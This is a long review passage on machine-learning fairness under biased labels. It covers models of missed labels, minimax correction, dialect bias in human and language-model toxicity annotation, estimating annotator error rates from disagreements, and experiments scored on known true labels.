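Under the halving model, a labeller overlooks a clear case as often as a doubtful one, so someone with a true probability of 99% has a recorded probability of about 50%. Under the odds model, that person's recorded probability is 97%, because the labeller mostly errs on doubtful cases. The odds model is also exactly right if the labels are correct but some positives are missing from the file at random. This follows from Sharma and Deshpande's formula for missing records. A factor of 8/3 then means that five eighths of the positives are missing.

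Someone who knows how the labels were produced may have good reason to prefer one model over another. An analyst can also check which model fits better if she can get true labels for people at a second recorded probability. With about 100 randomly chosen people whose recorded probability is 40%, she could usually tell a true rate of 80% from one of 64%.

### Preparing for the worst case

An analyst who can't tell which of the possible true distributions lies behind the data can choose the classifier whose worst error rate across those distributions is lowest. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at a Women in Machine Learning event at ICML 2026, takes this minimax approach.

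The answer depends on the uncertainty set, which is the set of distributions the analyst considers possible. Liou (2025), a master's thesis that develops what appears to be the same framework, assumes that flip rates are unknown and depend only on the group and the true label. It also assumes that the true label is independent of the group, so the set excludes distributions in which the groups' true base rates differ.

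Even with equal base rates, the set can contain very different explanations of the same data. Suppose the clinic's file lists 20% of group B and 40% of an equally large group A as ill. The file may be accurate for A, in which case the clinic missed half of B's cases, or it may be accurate for B and contain many false positives in A. The table gives the errors in group B under each possibility, ignoring any fairness constraint on the predictions.

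| Rule for group B | Errors if 200 are ill | Errors if 400 are ill | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Flag the higher-risk half | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Flag each member of the higher-risk half with probability 2/3 | 333 | 333 | 333 |

The third rule has the best worst case, although in each world some other rule does better. An analyst who thought one world much more likely would choose the rule that does best in that world.

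Liou proves that the worst-case problem reduces to minimising a corrected risk, which is the error rate on the recorded labels minus a correction with an explicit formula. An example with known flip rates shows why such a correction makes sense. Suppose 400 members of B are ill, the clinic missed 200 of them, and flagging the higher-risk half makes 400 errors on the recorded labels. Of the 200 missed patients, the rule flags 150, which wrongly count as errors on those labels, and overlooks 50, which wrongly count as correct. The true number of errors is therefore 400 − 150 + 50 = 300. When the flip rates are unknown, the correction has to allow for the least favourable ones in the set.

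Liou's thesis uses the result to derive two algorithms. One reweights the data and suits cases where the errors are mostly in one group's labels. The other solves the worst-case problem directly during training. In semi-synthetic experiments, both accuracy and fairness were better than with unconstrained training when Liou scored the methods on the unbiased distribution. According to the thesis, the methods also did about as well as existing fairness methods, or better. Scoring on the unbiased distribution is an advantage over most of Jiang and Nachum's tests. Such experiments show that a correction works when the labels are wrong in the assumed way, but they don't measure how often real labels are wrong in that way.

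### Assuming fairness in order to deliver it

Critics can object that several of these methods are circular. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, then adjust the weights until the predictions satisfy it too. Anchlia and Choi's model and Liou's thesis assume that the true label is independent of the group. If a disease is twice as common in one group, these methods will treat correct labels as biased and understate that group's risk or overstate the other's. A fair result is not evidence that the groups are alike, because the analyst assumed fairness from the start.

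Defenders can reply that ordinary training makes an assumption too, that both flip rates are zero in every group. The data support that assumption no better than they support equal base rates. Liou argues that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy arises partly because researchers measure accuracy against biased labels.

The reply is correct that every method needs an assumption, but that doesn't make equal base rates the right one. For drug arrests, equal base rates are closer to the truth than zero flip rates, but zero flip rates are far more plausible for a laboratory test that everyone took. Flip-rate correction avoids the circularity when the rates come from outside evidence, because it allows the groups to differ. Reweighting can also avoid it if the analyst supplies each group's known base rate as the target, much as Jiang and Nachum supplied the true share of 2s in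 MNIST.

A decision may also be justified without assuming that two groups have exactly the same rate of illness. In the clinic example, suppose the file contains no false positives and the clinic misses the same share of cases throughout group B. Flagging the higher-risk half is then the right decision whenever more than 333 of the group's 1,000 members are ill. Under the odds model, the threshold is 353. A doctor who believes that B is nearly as sick as a group with 400 cases can therefore flag that half without claiming that the two groups are equally sick.

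## Toxicity labels: estimating annotators' errors from their disagreements

The best source of flip rates is a sample of true labels, but companies that train classifiers to detect abusive posts rarely have one, because no objective test shows whether a post is offensive. They often have several people's opinions of the same post instead. Under some assumptions, an analyst can estimate how often each person is wrong from the pattern of their disagreements alone.

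### Dialect and the "offensive" label

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets that online workers had labelled for toxic language. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. In the first collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the second, of about 100,000, its correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

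Classifiers learned this pattern from the labels. One trained on the first collection wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the AAE tweets that had another label, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%). The 46.3% error rate is compatible with 94.3% accuracy only if at most one in eight AAE tweets in the test data had a label other than "offensive".

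The correlation does not prove that the labels are wrong. The first collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, and that search may have picked out unusually offensive AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. Their experiment provides better evidence. They had new workers judge 1,351 tweets, telling some workers each tweet's likely dialect and asking others to consider its author's likely race.

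| AAE tweets judged offensive | No information | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| To the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in each condition, so differences in content cannot explain the fall. However, some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of the workers were White.

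In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

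### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly use large language models to label text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and AAE, with the same content, and had 19 models label each version. Eighteen models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and all 19 labelled them angry more often. The average gap in toxicity labels across all 19 models was 9.1 percentage points. Twenty invented messages are a small sample, but the models came from nine organisations, so switching to another model is unlikely to solve the problem.

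Newer models share other errors, such as flagging non-toxic comments that address someone as "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models with crowd workers on news comments. Among comments that most workers considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. All seven language models they tested flagged non-toxic comments with many second-person words too often. Because replies deep in a thread address people more often, Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, while the workers' labels showed a slight fall. Correcting Haiku's labels with its overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, because its errors depended on the wording.

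### How three labellers can reveal their own error rates

Suppose three people label the same tweets as offensive or not. There are eight possible patterns of votes, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the data give seven independent numbers. If each person's errors are independent of the others' once we know whether a tweet is truly offensive, there are also seven unknowns. These are the share of tweets that are truly offensive (π), three true positive rates (t₁, t₂, t₃) and three false positive rates (f₁, f₂, f₃).

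The solution uses covariances. The covariance of two labellers is the share of tweets they both flag minus the share they would both flag if their votes were unrelated. Writing d for a labeller's t − f, the covariance of labellers 1 and 2 is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π) d₁d₂,

and likewise for the other pairs. The corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of the three votes after subtracting each labeller's mean, is

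T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d₁d₂d₃.

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes every d:

T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

The left side can be computed from the votes, so the equation determines π, except that 20% and 80% fit equally well. The error rates then follow from the covariances and from how often each labeller flags a tweet. To choose between the two solutions, the analyst must assume that at least one labeller beats chance, meaning t is greater than f. Otherwise, the same votes could come from labellers who use the two labels in reverse. The other labellers' votes must also carry some information about the truth.

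Dawid and Skene used this structure in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates without true labels. Kruskal's 1977 theorem about three-way arrays of numbers gives conditions under which the solution is unique.

### When annotators misread the same tweets

The method allows error rates to differ between dialects, since an analyst can solve the equations separately for each. But it fails if the annotators share a prejudice that leads them to misread the same tweets.

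Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AAE tweets are offensive and another 200 are harmless but contain wording that the annotators mistake for abuse. Three annotators each independently flag 80% of the tweets in both groups and 10% of the remaining 600. The votes would look the same if 400 tweets were offensive and none were systematically misread, so the equations estimate that 400 are offensive. In the table, 1,000 tweets in White-aligned English include 200 offensive ones and none that the annotators systematically misread.

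| | AAE, estimated | AAE, true | White-aligned, estimated and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share offensive | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 27.5% | 10% |

The annotators appear equally accurate in both dialects. An analyst who used these estimates to correct the labels would make the same correction in both and keep all of the bias.

The method overestimates the share of offensive tweets because the annotators misread the same harmless ones. If each annotator instead wrongly flagged a random 27.5% of the harmless AAE tweets, the false positive rate would be the same, but the method would correctly find that 20% of the tweets were offensive. All three would then agree in flagging about 119 tweets, compared with 205 when they misread the same ones. The method treats the extra agreement as evidence that more tweets are offensive.

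Replacing one annotator with someone who knows the dialect doesn't fix this. Suppose she flags 80% of offensive tweets and 10% of all harmless ones, while the other two annotators are unchanged. The equations still give 40% as the share of tweets that are offensive. They also put her true positive rate at only 45%, so she appears to be the worst of the three annotators although she is the most accurate. Her estimated rate is so low because the equations count the misread tweets she passes as offensive tweets she missed.

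Adding annotators can reveal some shared errors. With three, the equations have a solution for almost any small departure from independence, so we can't use the fit to test for independence. Four annotators give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. In the example, though, the votes of even a hundred annotators would pass such checks, because they are independent once we know whether a tweet is offensive or contains the misread wording.

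The error can be large with real votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) analysed 1,000 items that three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) had labelled for toxicity. Experts judged 65% of the items toxic, but the equations above give 51% when applied to the models' votes. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic items. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all three would have missed only 4.5%. The equations therefore count many of the shared misses as non-toxic and overstate the models' accuracy on toxic items. For example, they estimate GPT-4's true positive rate as 97% instead of 79.5%.

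Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

### Replacing or weakening independence

Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption. They prove that, without any other restriction, the votes are consistent with every prevalence from 0 to 100%. Assuming only that toxic items tend to get at least as many votes as other items does not narrow the range, but evidence about accuracy from a sample with expert labels does. If a model flags a share m of all items, catches at least a share a of the toxic ones and clears at least a share b of the rest, the prevalence lies between (m + b − 1)/b and m/a. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of items, and cautious estimates of a and b were 75.5% and 82.3%, so the prevalence is between 46.8% and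 74.4%. This range is wide, though it includes the experts' figure. To compare dialects, an analyst would need values of a and b for each one, from experts who do not share the annotators' prejudice.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that labellers' errors are independent among items with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, difficulty and a numerical summary of the text. Labellers may then share a source of error if the features capture it. The method estimates error rates that vary with those features and uses them to correct later analyses, such as regressions.

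They tested it on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, using labels from three language models. When they repeated the analysis on resampled data, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the result based on expert labels 86% of the time. Intervals from analyses that treated a single model's labels as correct did so between 15% and 57% of the time. In a simulation where the assumption held exactly, the figure for the new method was about 95%. The lower figure on the real data suggests that the assumption was only roughly true there, but the method still did much better than ignoring the errors.

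Whether the method would correct a prejudice against a dialect depends on whether annotators can still tell offensive tweets in that dialect from harmless ones. Suppose the features single out the 200 misread tweets in the example, and each annotator flags 80% of them at random, so the votes are uncorrelated. These votes fit two explanations equally well: all the tweets are offensive and the true positive rate is 80%, or all are harmless and the false positive rate is 80%. The method rules out such cases by requiring that both offensive and harmless items occur at every value of the features, and that annotators flag the two at different rates. If some tweets with the wording were offensive and annotators flagged those more often than the harmless ones, the method could recover the right share.

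Egami and Shin recommend choosing labellers who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a mix of human annotators and models from different companies. This should help with the word "you", which misleads people much less than models. It is less likely to help with AAE, which both crowd workers and models tend to rate as more toxic. When there is serious doubt that the labellers' errors are independent, Egami and Shin advise collecting at least a few true labels.

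### Fair aggregation and borrowed labels

Many projects take a majority vote of their annotators. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the gap between groups in the share of positive labels. Singer and colleagues assume that annotators vote independently given the truth, the item's features and the group, and that enough annotators are competent. Under these assumptions, the gap in the majority's labels converges to the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows. If competent annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others may be wrong every time, more than 62.5% of annotators must be competent.

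A majority vote among a small group of annotators can enlarge a bias they share. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of flagging a borderline comment in one dialect and a 40% chance in the other. A majority of 15 independent annotators will flag 79% of such comments in the first dialect and 21% in the second, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 57. In the AAE example, adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate, because each annotator is right about only 20% of the misread tweets. The majority of a very large crowd would almost certainly flag all 200 of them.

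To remove such gaps, Singer and colleagues' algorithm raises the cut-off for a positive label in one group and lowers it in the other until the shares are nearly equal, while keeping estimated accuracy as high as possible. This enforces demographic parity but does not recover the true labels. If a large crowd flags 200 offensive AAE tweets, 200 AAE tweets it has misread and 200 other tweets, the algorithm could equalise the groups by keeping only 200 of the 400 AAE flags. Because it cannot distinguish the offensive AAE tweets from the misread ones, it would keep about 100 of each. The shares would then match the true ones, but half of the flagged AAE tweets would be harmless and half of the offensive AAE tweets would go unflagged.

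Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, try to repair individual labels. In weak supervision, cheap sources such as keyword rules or existing models provide the labels, and an algorithm combines them. Shin and colleagues assume that each source works best on a certain kind of item, and that one group's items are a transformed copy of the other's. Their method has four steps:

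1. Estimate each source's accuracy in each group from its agreement with the other sources.
2. If a source is much less accurate in one group, match that group's items to the other's using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.
3. Give each matched item the source's label for its nearest neighbour in the better-served group.
4. Combine the sources as usual.

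The idea suits some examples of dialect. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a toxicity detector owned by Google's parent company, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although speakers of African American English understand the first as harmless. If the method matched these two sentences, the first would get the second's label. But it matches items by their measured features, and the first sentence's nearest neighbour could be an insult containing the same word. The method also works only if the transformation preserves true labels. If one group really posts more abuse, matching the two distributions can hide the difference.

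On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, one version of the method raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 13.3 points to 3.7. On CivilComments, a set of news comments, the same version raised accuracy from 85.4% to 88.2% and cut the gap in positive predictions from 56.0 points to 2.8. But the F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most toxic comments with few false alarms, fell from 0.22 to 0.05. Only about 10% of the comments were toxic, so a classifier that flags almost nothing can have high accuracy and a small gap in positive predictions.

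A prejudice shared by all the sources could also prevent the correction from starting. If the three annotators in the AAE example were sources, the first step would put their accuracy at about 86% for AAE and 88% for White-aligned English. Their true accuracy for AAE is 74%, but the estimated gap of two points might be too small to trigger the matching.

### If there is no single true label

All of these methods are open to the objection that a tweet may have no single true label to recover, because whether it is offensive may depend on who wrote it, who reads it and what they know about each other. Sap and colleagues' results support this objection. They conclude that text alone does not determine offensiveness, and their workers rated more tweets as offensive to someone than as offensive to themselves. The 42.5% and 30.1% in their experiment could both be correct answers to different questions.

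The analyst must then decide what counts as the true label. One option is the majority opinion of an unlimited number of raters from the same pool. Yue and Vance estimate such a "noise-free majority" from the votes on each comment. Under this definition, adding raters brings the estimate closer to the truth, but a prejudice that most of the pool shares becomes part of the truth. In the AAE example, the correct number of offensive tweets would be 400.

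Another option is to specify whose judgement counts and what they should know, for example AAE speakers who can see the whole conversation. The true function q(x, a) is then the probability that such a reader finds a post offensive, and the ordinary crowd's label is a proxy for that reader's judgement. A company can ask AAE speakers to judge a random sample of posts, whereas nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended. Yue and Vance use human labels from a random sample to correct estimates based on a model's labels, without assuming anything about the model's errors. Their human labels come from the ordinary crowd, so the corrected estimates would retain the crowd's prejudices. With labels from AAE speakers, the same calculation would estimate those speakers' opinion instead.

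Choosing the readers is partly a question of values, and data on disagreement cannot settle it. People who reject the idea of a true label can still object to unequal treatment. If two messages mean the same thing and annotators flag only the one in AAE, the dialect has changed the label, whatever the right label is. Törnberg's paired messages show this kind of unequal treatment by the models, but they do not show how many messages in either dialect a model should flag.

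## Experiments in which the true labels were known

To test whether a correction recovers the truth, researchers have to train a model on biased labels and score it on true ones. Most fairness benchmarks don't allow this because they contain only one set of labels, so a model that reproduces any bias in them scores better than one that removes it. In the earlier hiring example, the best rule made 50 more errors than the one from ordinary training when scored on the recorded labels, but 100 fewer when scored on the true ones.

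Some researchers get true labels by simulating a whole population. Others take a real data set, treat its labels as correct, and corrupt a copy for training. A few have used two sets of labels for the same people or posts. In all these designs, the result depends heavily on whether the correction assumes the kind of bias the labels have.

### When fairness and accuracy rise together

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the common belief that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. They simulated people whose true labels were independent of group, then added increasing amounts of bias to the labels. They also used the COMPAS data, treating its rearrest labels as correct and adding bias to them. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' selection rates and accuracy by an F1 score averaged over the positive and negative classes.

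The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than ordinarily trained ones on the biased labels, as earlier studies had found. They scored better on the unbiased labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. The design favoured this result, because the methods pushed the groups' selection rates together and the true rates were equal. Equal selection rates alone did not guarantee it, since random guessing also satisfies demographic parity.

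In COMPAS the recorded rates differ between groups, so Wick and colleagues removed people from one version of the data until the rates matched. In the version without this step, the fairness methods reduced accuracy on the unbiased labels when the added bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large. To see why, suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B are truly positive, and a fair method predicts 50% for both, which is 10 points too high for B. If the labeller misses a tenth of B's positives, ordinary training puts B's rate only 4 points too low. If the labeller misses half of them, ordinary training puts it 20 points too low, so the fair method is closer.

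They then kept the label bias at 20% and left more and more of the protected group's positives out of the training data. Ordinary training became unfair to that group. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data, one of them reweighting, overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Their own method avoided both errors by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

η × (average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other)²,

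where η sets the strength of the penalty. The method computes these averages on unlabelled people instead of the training data. In the experiment, the unlabelled people were representative of the population. A company could do the same only if it had kept a list of everyone who applied.

### Flipped labels and missing people need different corrections

Favier and colleagues explain this overcompensation mathematically. Flipped labels don't change who is in the data, so if the groups' base rates are equal, a learner is right to close the gap in average predictions. When people are missing from the data, the correct gap changes. Suppose half of each group has an 80% chance of being suitable for a job and the other half has a 20% chance, so the true average is 50% in both groups.

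If half of B's suitable applicants are missing from the file, it contains 750 of the group's 1,000 applicants, 300 strong and 450 weak. The true function averages 44% over these people, compared with 50% in group A, so it violates demographic parity on this file. A learner that closes the gap by raising every prediction in B by 6 points will favour B once the company uses it on all applicants. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap must remain if positives are more likely than negatives to go missing in one group but not in the other, unless the features carry no information about the label in the affected group.

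The researchers conclude that penalising the gap between groups is suited to data with flipped labels, while reweighting is suited to data with missing people. Losing positives at random multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by a constant, and so does reweighting. Reweighting therefore restores the original odds exactly if the dataset has the correct overall share of positives.

Experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier so that a second model can't predict the group from its outputs, did best on flipped labels and overcompensated when people were missing. Reweighting fell short even when people were missing, perhaps because it has less effect on the random forests they used. Favier and colleagues also interpret Wick and colleagues' results as evidence that reweighting corrects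 for missing people, but Wick and colleagues report that it overcompensated. Their experiment also included biased labels, so it didn't test the effect of missing people alone.

Favier and colleagues also consider a world in which group makes no difference once the features are known. In one of their examples, employers accept 75% of men and 50% of women with a master's degree, and 100% of men and 67% of women with a doctorate. At both levels, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if employers overlooked a third of suitable women at random. Leaving sex out of the model is a natural remedy in such a world, but Favier and colleagues warn that it may achieve little if the other features reveal sex.

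### Which fairness criteria survive the errors?

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2023) examines whether a fairness criterion that a firm enforces on biased data will also hold on the true data. The firm accepts everyone above a cut-off score, which can differ by group.

| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
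|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| Scores too low for qualified members of the disadvantaged group | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The first two rows are theorems about random label flips, and the last comes from a simulation. A criterion still works when the errors don't affect the part of the data it uses. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be correct, so any of these errors can make it fail.

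Decisions can get worse while still satisfying a fairness criterion. When the firm's data mislabel qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified, the cut-offs rise for both groups, and the firm rejects qualified people from each.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory on FICO credit scores, taking the recorded repayment rates as the truth. They multiplied Black borrowers' repayment probabilities by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.5. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender with no fairness constraint rejected every Black applicant. This can happen because cutting all of a group's probabilities by 15% leaves none above 85%, so a lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment rejects the whole group. Every fairness criterion prevented this exclusion. Demographic parity and equal true positive rates continued to hold on the true data, but when the lender tried to equalise false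 positive rates, the gap between them rose from under 1 percentage point to about 4.

The Adult census data and the German credit data gave similar results, except that true positive rates stayed equal in the German data when the researchers flipped the labels of unqualified people over 30. Only 15.2% of the people in that data set were unqualified and over 30, and the true positive rates were already high.

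### Adding people whose labels are biased

Researchers often recommend collecting more data on disadvantaged groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares leaving such a group out of the training data with flipping its positive labels to negative. The table shows the percentage-point gap in true positive rates between groups for five of the eight comparisons.

| Data set and disadvantaged group | No added bias | Group left out entirely | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
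|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| US employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Leaving a group out often did little harm, probably because what the model learned from the other group also applied to it. With flipped labels, the model learns something false about the group. The paper suggests that when a fifth of a group's positives carry the wrong label, it may be better to leave the group out. Leaving it out was better in six of the eight comparisons, but by more than one standard deviation in only one, for unmarried people in the Adult data. Leaving them out had narrowed the gap even without flipped labels.

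The gaps in the last two rows are small because flipping one group's labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups, so the models missed more people without the gap growing much. The models did not receive the sensitive attribute, so they could not confine the bias to one group unless other features revealed who belonged to it. Classifiers could predict sex from the chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.998, but the AUC for predicting race was only 0.68 in the employment data and 0.69 in COMPAS. Leaving out the sensitive attribute can therefore spread the error across groups instead of removing it.

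In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested five strategies for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses whom to label next. Three of the strategies were designed to reduce unfairness. In the Adult data, a label is positive if the person earns more than $50,000, as about 31% of men and 11% of women do. They treated income as a biased proxy for something like the pay a person's skills deserve. To create true labels, they changed randomly chosen negative labels for women to positive until the two rates matched.

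The experiments began with 10 labelled people and added up to 200 more. Under one of the fairness-aware strategies, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank on the recorded labels but grew on the true ones. The recorded labels also made the wrong group look disadvantaged. A rule that predicts a low income for every woman is correct for 89% of women on the recorded labels but only 69% on the true ones. An algorithm that looks for the group with lower accuracy may then collect more data on men. The strategy that looked fairest of the five on the recorded labels was the least fair on the true ones.

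The flip rate in this simulation varies with a woman's recorded probability. Changing recorded negatives at random implies that the labeller missed about 81% of the true positives among women with a recorded probability of 5%, but only 5% among those with a recorded probability of 80%. A correction that assumed one flip rate for all women would therefore be wrong here.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about 10 crowd workers. As a worst case, they trained on the label each tweet received from the worker whose accuracy differed most between dialects. As they added tweets, the accuracy gap between African American English and other tweets shrank when measured against these labels but grew when measured against the reference labels. These were majority votes from the 25,000-tweet collection in which Sap and colleagues found a link between dialect and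 the label "offensive". Li and colleagues accept that the reference labels may also be biased, in which case their results would understate the problem.

### Supplying a model of the bias

A method can recover a great deal when researchers specify how the labels went wrong. *ProbLog4Fairness*, which describes the biasing process as a small probabilistic program, tests this on simulated data with three kinds of bias. In one, the labels are wrong. In another, called measurement bias, the features are wrong but the labels depend on the correct features. For example, days worked in the past three years understate the job stability of a woman who took maternity leave.

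To correct for measurement bias, the program averages the predictions for each possible true value of the feature, weighted by its probability. Suppose a woman's record suggests that her job is unstable, but there is a 30% chance that the record is wrong. If the classifier predicts an 80% chance of repayment if her job is stable and 40% if it is unstable, her corrected prediction is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%.

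The third kind, historical bias, is different because the records may be accurate. Discrimination may have lowered some people's incomes and so made them more likely to default. The "unbiased" labels in the simulation describe what would have happened without discrimination, so a bank could never collect them.

When given the correct bias probabilities, the program came close to the accuracy and fairness of a model trained on unbiased data in all three cases. The competing methods were mostly fair but less accurate. When the simulation included real differences between groups, the competing methods removed those too, while the program removed only the bias.

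When the true label-bias probability was 30%, the program was most accurate if it assumed 30%, but small errors in the assumed probability made little difference. This makes sense because a small error changes decisions only for people near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, a labeller misses 30% of positives, and an analyst assumes 20%. Someone whose true probability of being positive is 60% then has a recorded probability of 42%. The analyst corrects this to 52.5%, which still leads to the right decision. An analyst who assumed 10% would correct it only to 47% and make the wrong decision.

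### Errors made by people

Lenders and Calders published a benchmark in 2023 that contains real outcomes and biased human judgements of the same people. It covers 856 students, with features such as sex, study time and weekly alcohol consumption. The true label is whether the student passed an exam. To obtain biased labels, Lenders and Calders primed people in a way that produced a bias against male students, then asked them to predict each student's result from some of the student's features.

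The annotators did not know who had passed, so among students with identical features, those who passed were no more likely to receive a positive label than those who failed. These errors differ from random flips, which start from the true label and sometimes reverse it. Suppose 60% of students with some profile pass, and annotators give a positive label to 30% of all students with that profile. If the annotators are guessing, 40% of those positive labels are wrong. If they knew the results and overlooked half of the passes, all the positive labels would be right.

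The recorded rate is 30% in both cases, so a model learns the same thing about this profile. But annotators who exaggerate the effect of drinking may rank students who drink below students with other profiles who are less likely to pass. Random flips preserve the ranking within a group, whereas these errors may not, and changing the cut-off can't correct a wrong ranking.

*ProbLog4Fairness* nevertheless modelled the errors as flips that depend only on sex, and assumed that the flip rates were known. It achieved a higher F1 score on the exam results than the competing fairness methods, and the gap between the sexes in its predictions was close to the true gap. But it fell further short of a model trained on true labels than it had in the simulations, as one would expect if the errors also depended on other features. Two simpler versions did better still, one assuming that no failing student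 had been labelled as passing and the other that only one sex's labels were biased. This is probably because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate the rate of false positives well.

The ranking of the methods again depended on the labels. The method that did best on the exam results appeared worse than the competing methods on the human predictions. *ABCFair* uses the same students and treats their parents' education as a sensitive attribute in addition to sex.

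*ProbLog4Fairness* also used photographs of celebrities, with original labels for whether each person's mouth was slightly open and a cleaned version of those labels. Training on the cleaned labels improved the F1 score by about 10%. The program recovered part of this gain when its flip rates depended on one other attribute, such as whether the person was smiling. It did much better when the rates depended on smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones together. The labellers' errors evidently depended on more than one attribute, so allowing for only one left much of the bias in place.

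Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study labels that mark which pixels belong to an object, such as a skin lesion. Annotators may draw looser or tighter outlines for one group than for another. In one data set, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines on photographs of women. In two others, they used outlines from real annotators with different styles, but decided which group would get which style. They left a fourth data set, of skin images, unchanged, and can't tell whether its differences between skin tones come from label errors.

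To look for bias, Parikh and colleagues apply confident learning to each pixel and measure the direction of the disagreements between the annotator and the model. Suppose the two outlines together cover 1,000 pixels. If the model confidently excludes 120 pixels that the annotator included and adds 20 that the annotator left out, the score is (120 − 20)/1,000 = 0.1, which suggests that the annotator's outline is too loose. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also be wrong.

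The correction learns a drawing style for each group, ignores the suspect group's labels near the edges of objects, and then draws every outline in the other group's style. This reduces disparities if the other group has the cleaner labels. If the wrong group is treated as suspect, every outline would be drawn in the faulty style. When nobody knows which group has the cleaner labels, the method picks the one with the lower loss early in training, but that group may just have easier images.

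### How much of the evidence is simulated

The next table compares the main tests. "Match" means that the correction assumed the kind of bias that was present.

| Test | True labels | Biased labels | Match? | Result on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wick and colleagues, flipped labels | Simulated, or original COMPAS labels | Simulated | Yes, if base rates were equal | Fairer and more accurate |
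| Wick and colleagues, missing people | Simulated | Simulated | Only with representative unlabelled data | Other fair methods overcompensated |
| Favier and colleagues, reweighting for missing people | Simulated | Simulated | Yes | Fell short |
| Li and colleagues, tweets | Majority votes | Individual workers | No, the method trusted the labels | Gap grew with more data |
| *ProbLog4Fairness*, simulations | Simulated | Simulated | Yes | Close to training on true labels |
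| *ProbLog4Fairness*, students | Exam results | Human predictions | Partly | Better than other methods, but further from training on true labels |

Methods usually did well when their assumptions matched the bias, though Favier and colleagues' test of reweighting shows that a match is not always enough. But in the simulations, the researchers chose the bias and could give the method a correct description of it, which a hospital or court would have to work out. The tests with human errors are closer to real use, but the researchers still shaped the bias by priming the annotators or selecting the most biased workers.

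Experiments that add bias to a data set and treat its original labels as true measure how well a method removes the added bias, but they can penalise the method for removing bias that was already there. The COMPAS labels, for example, record rearrest. If police missed some reoffenders, a method that correctly identified them would appear less accurate.
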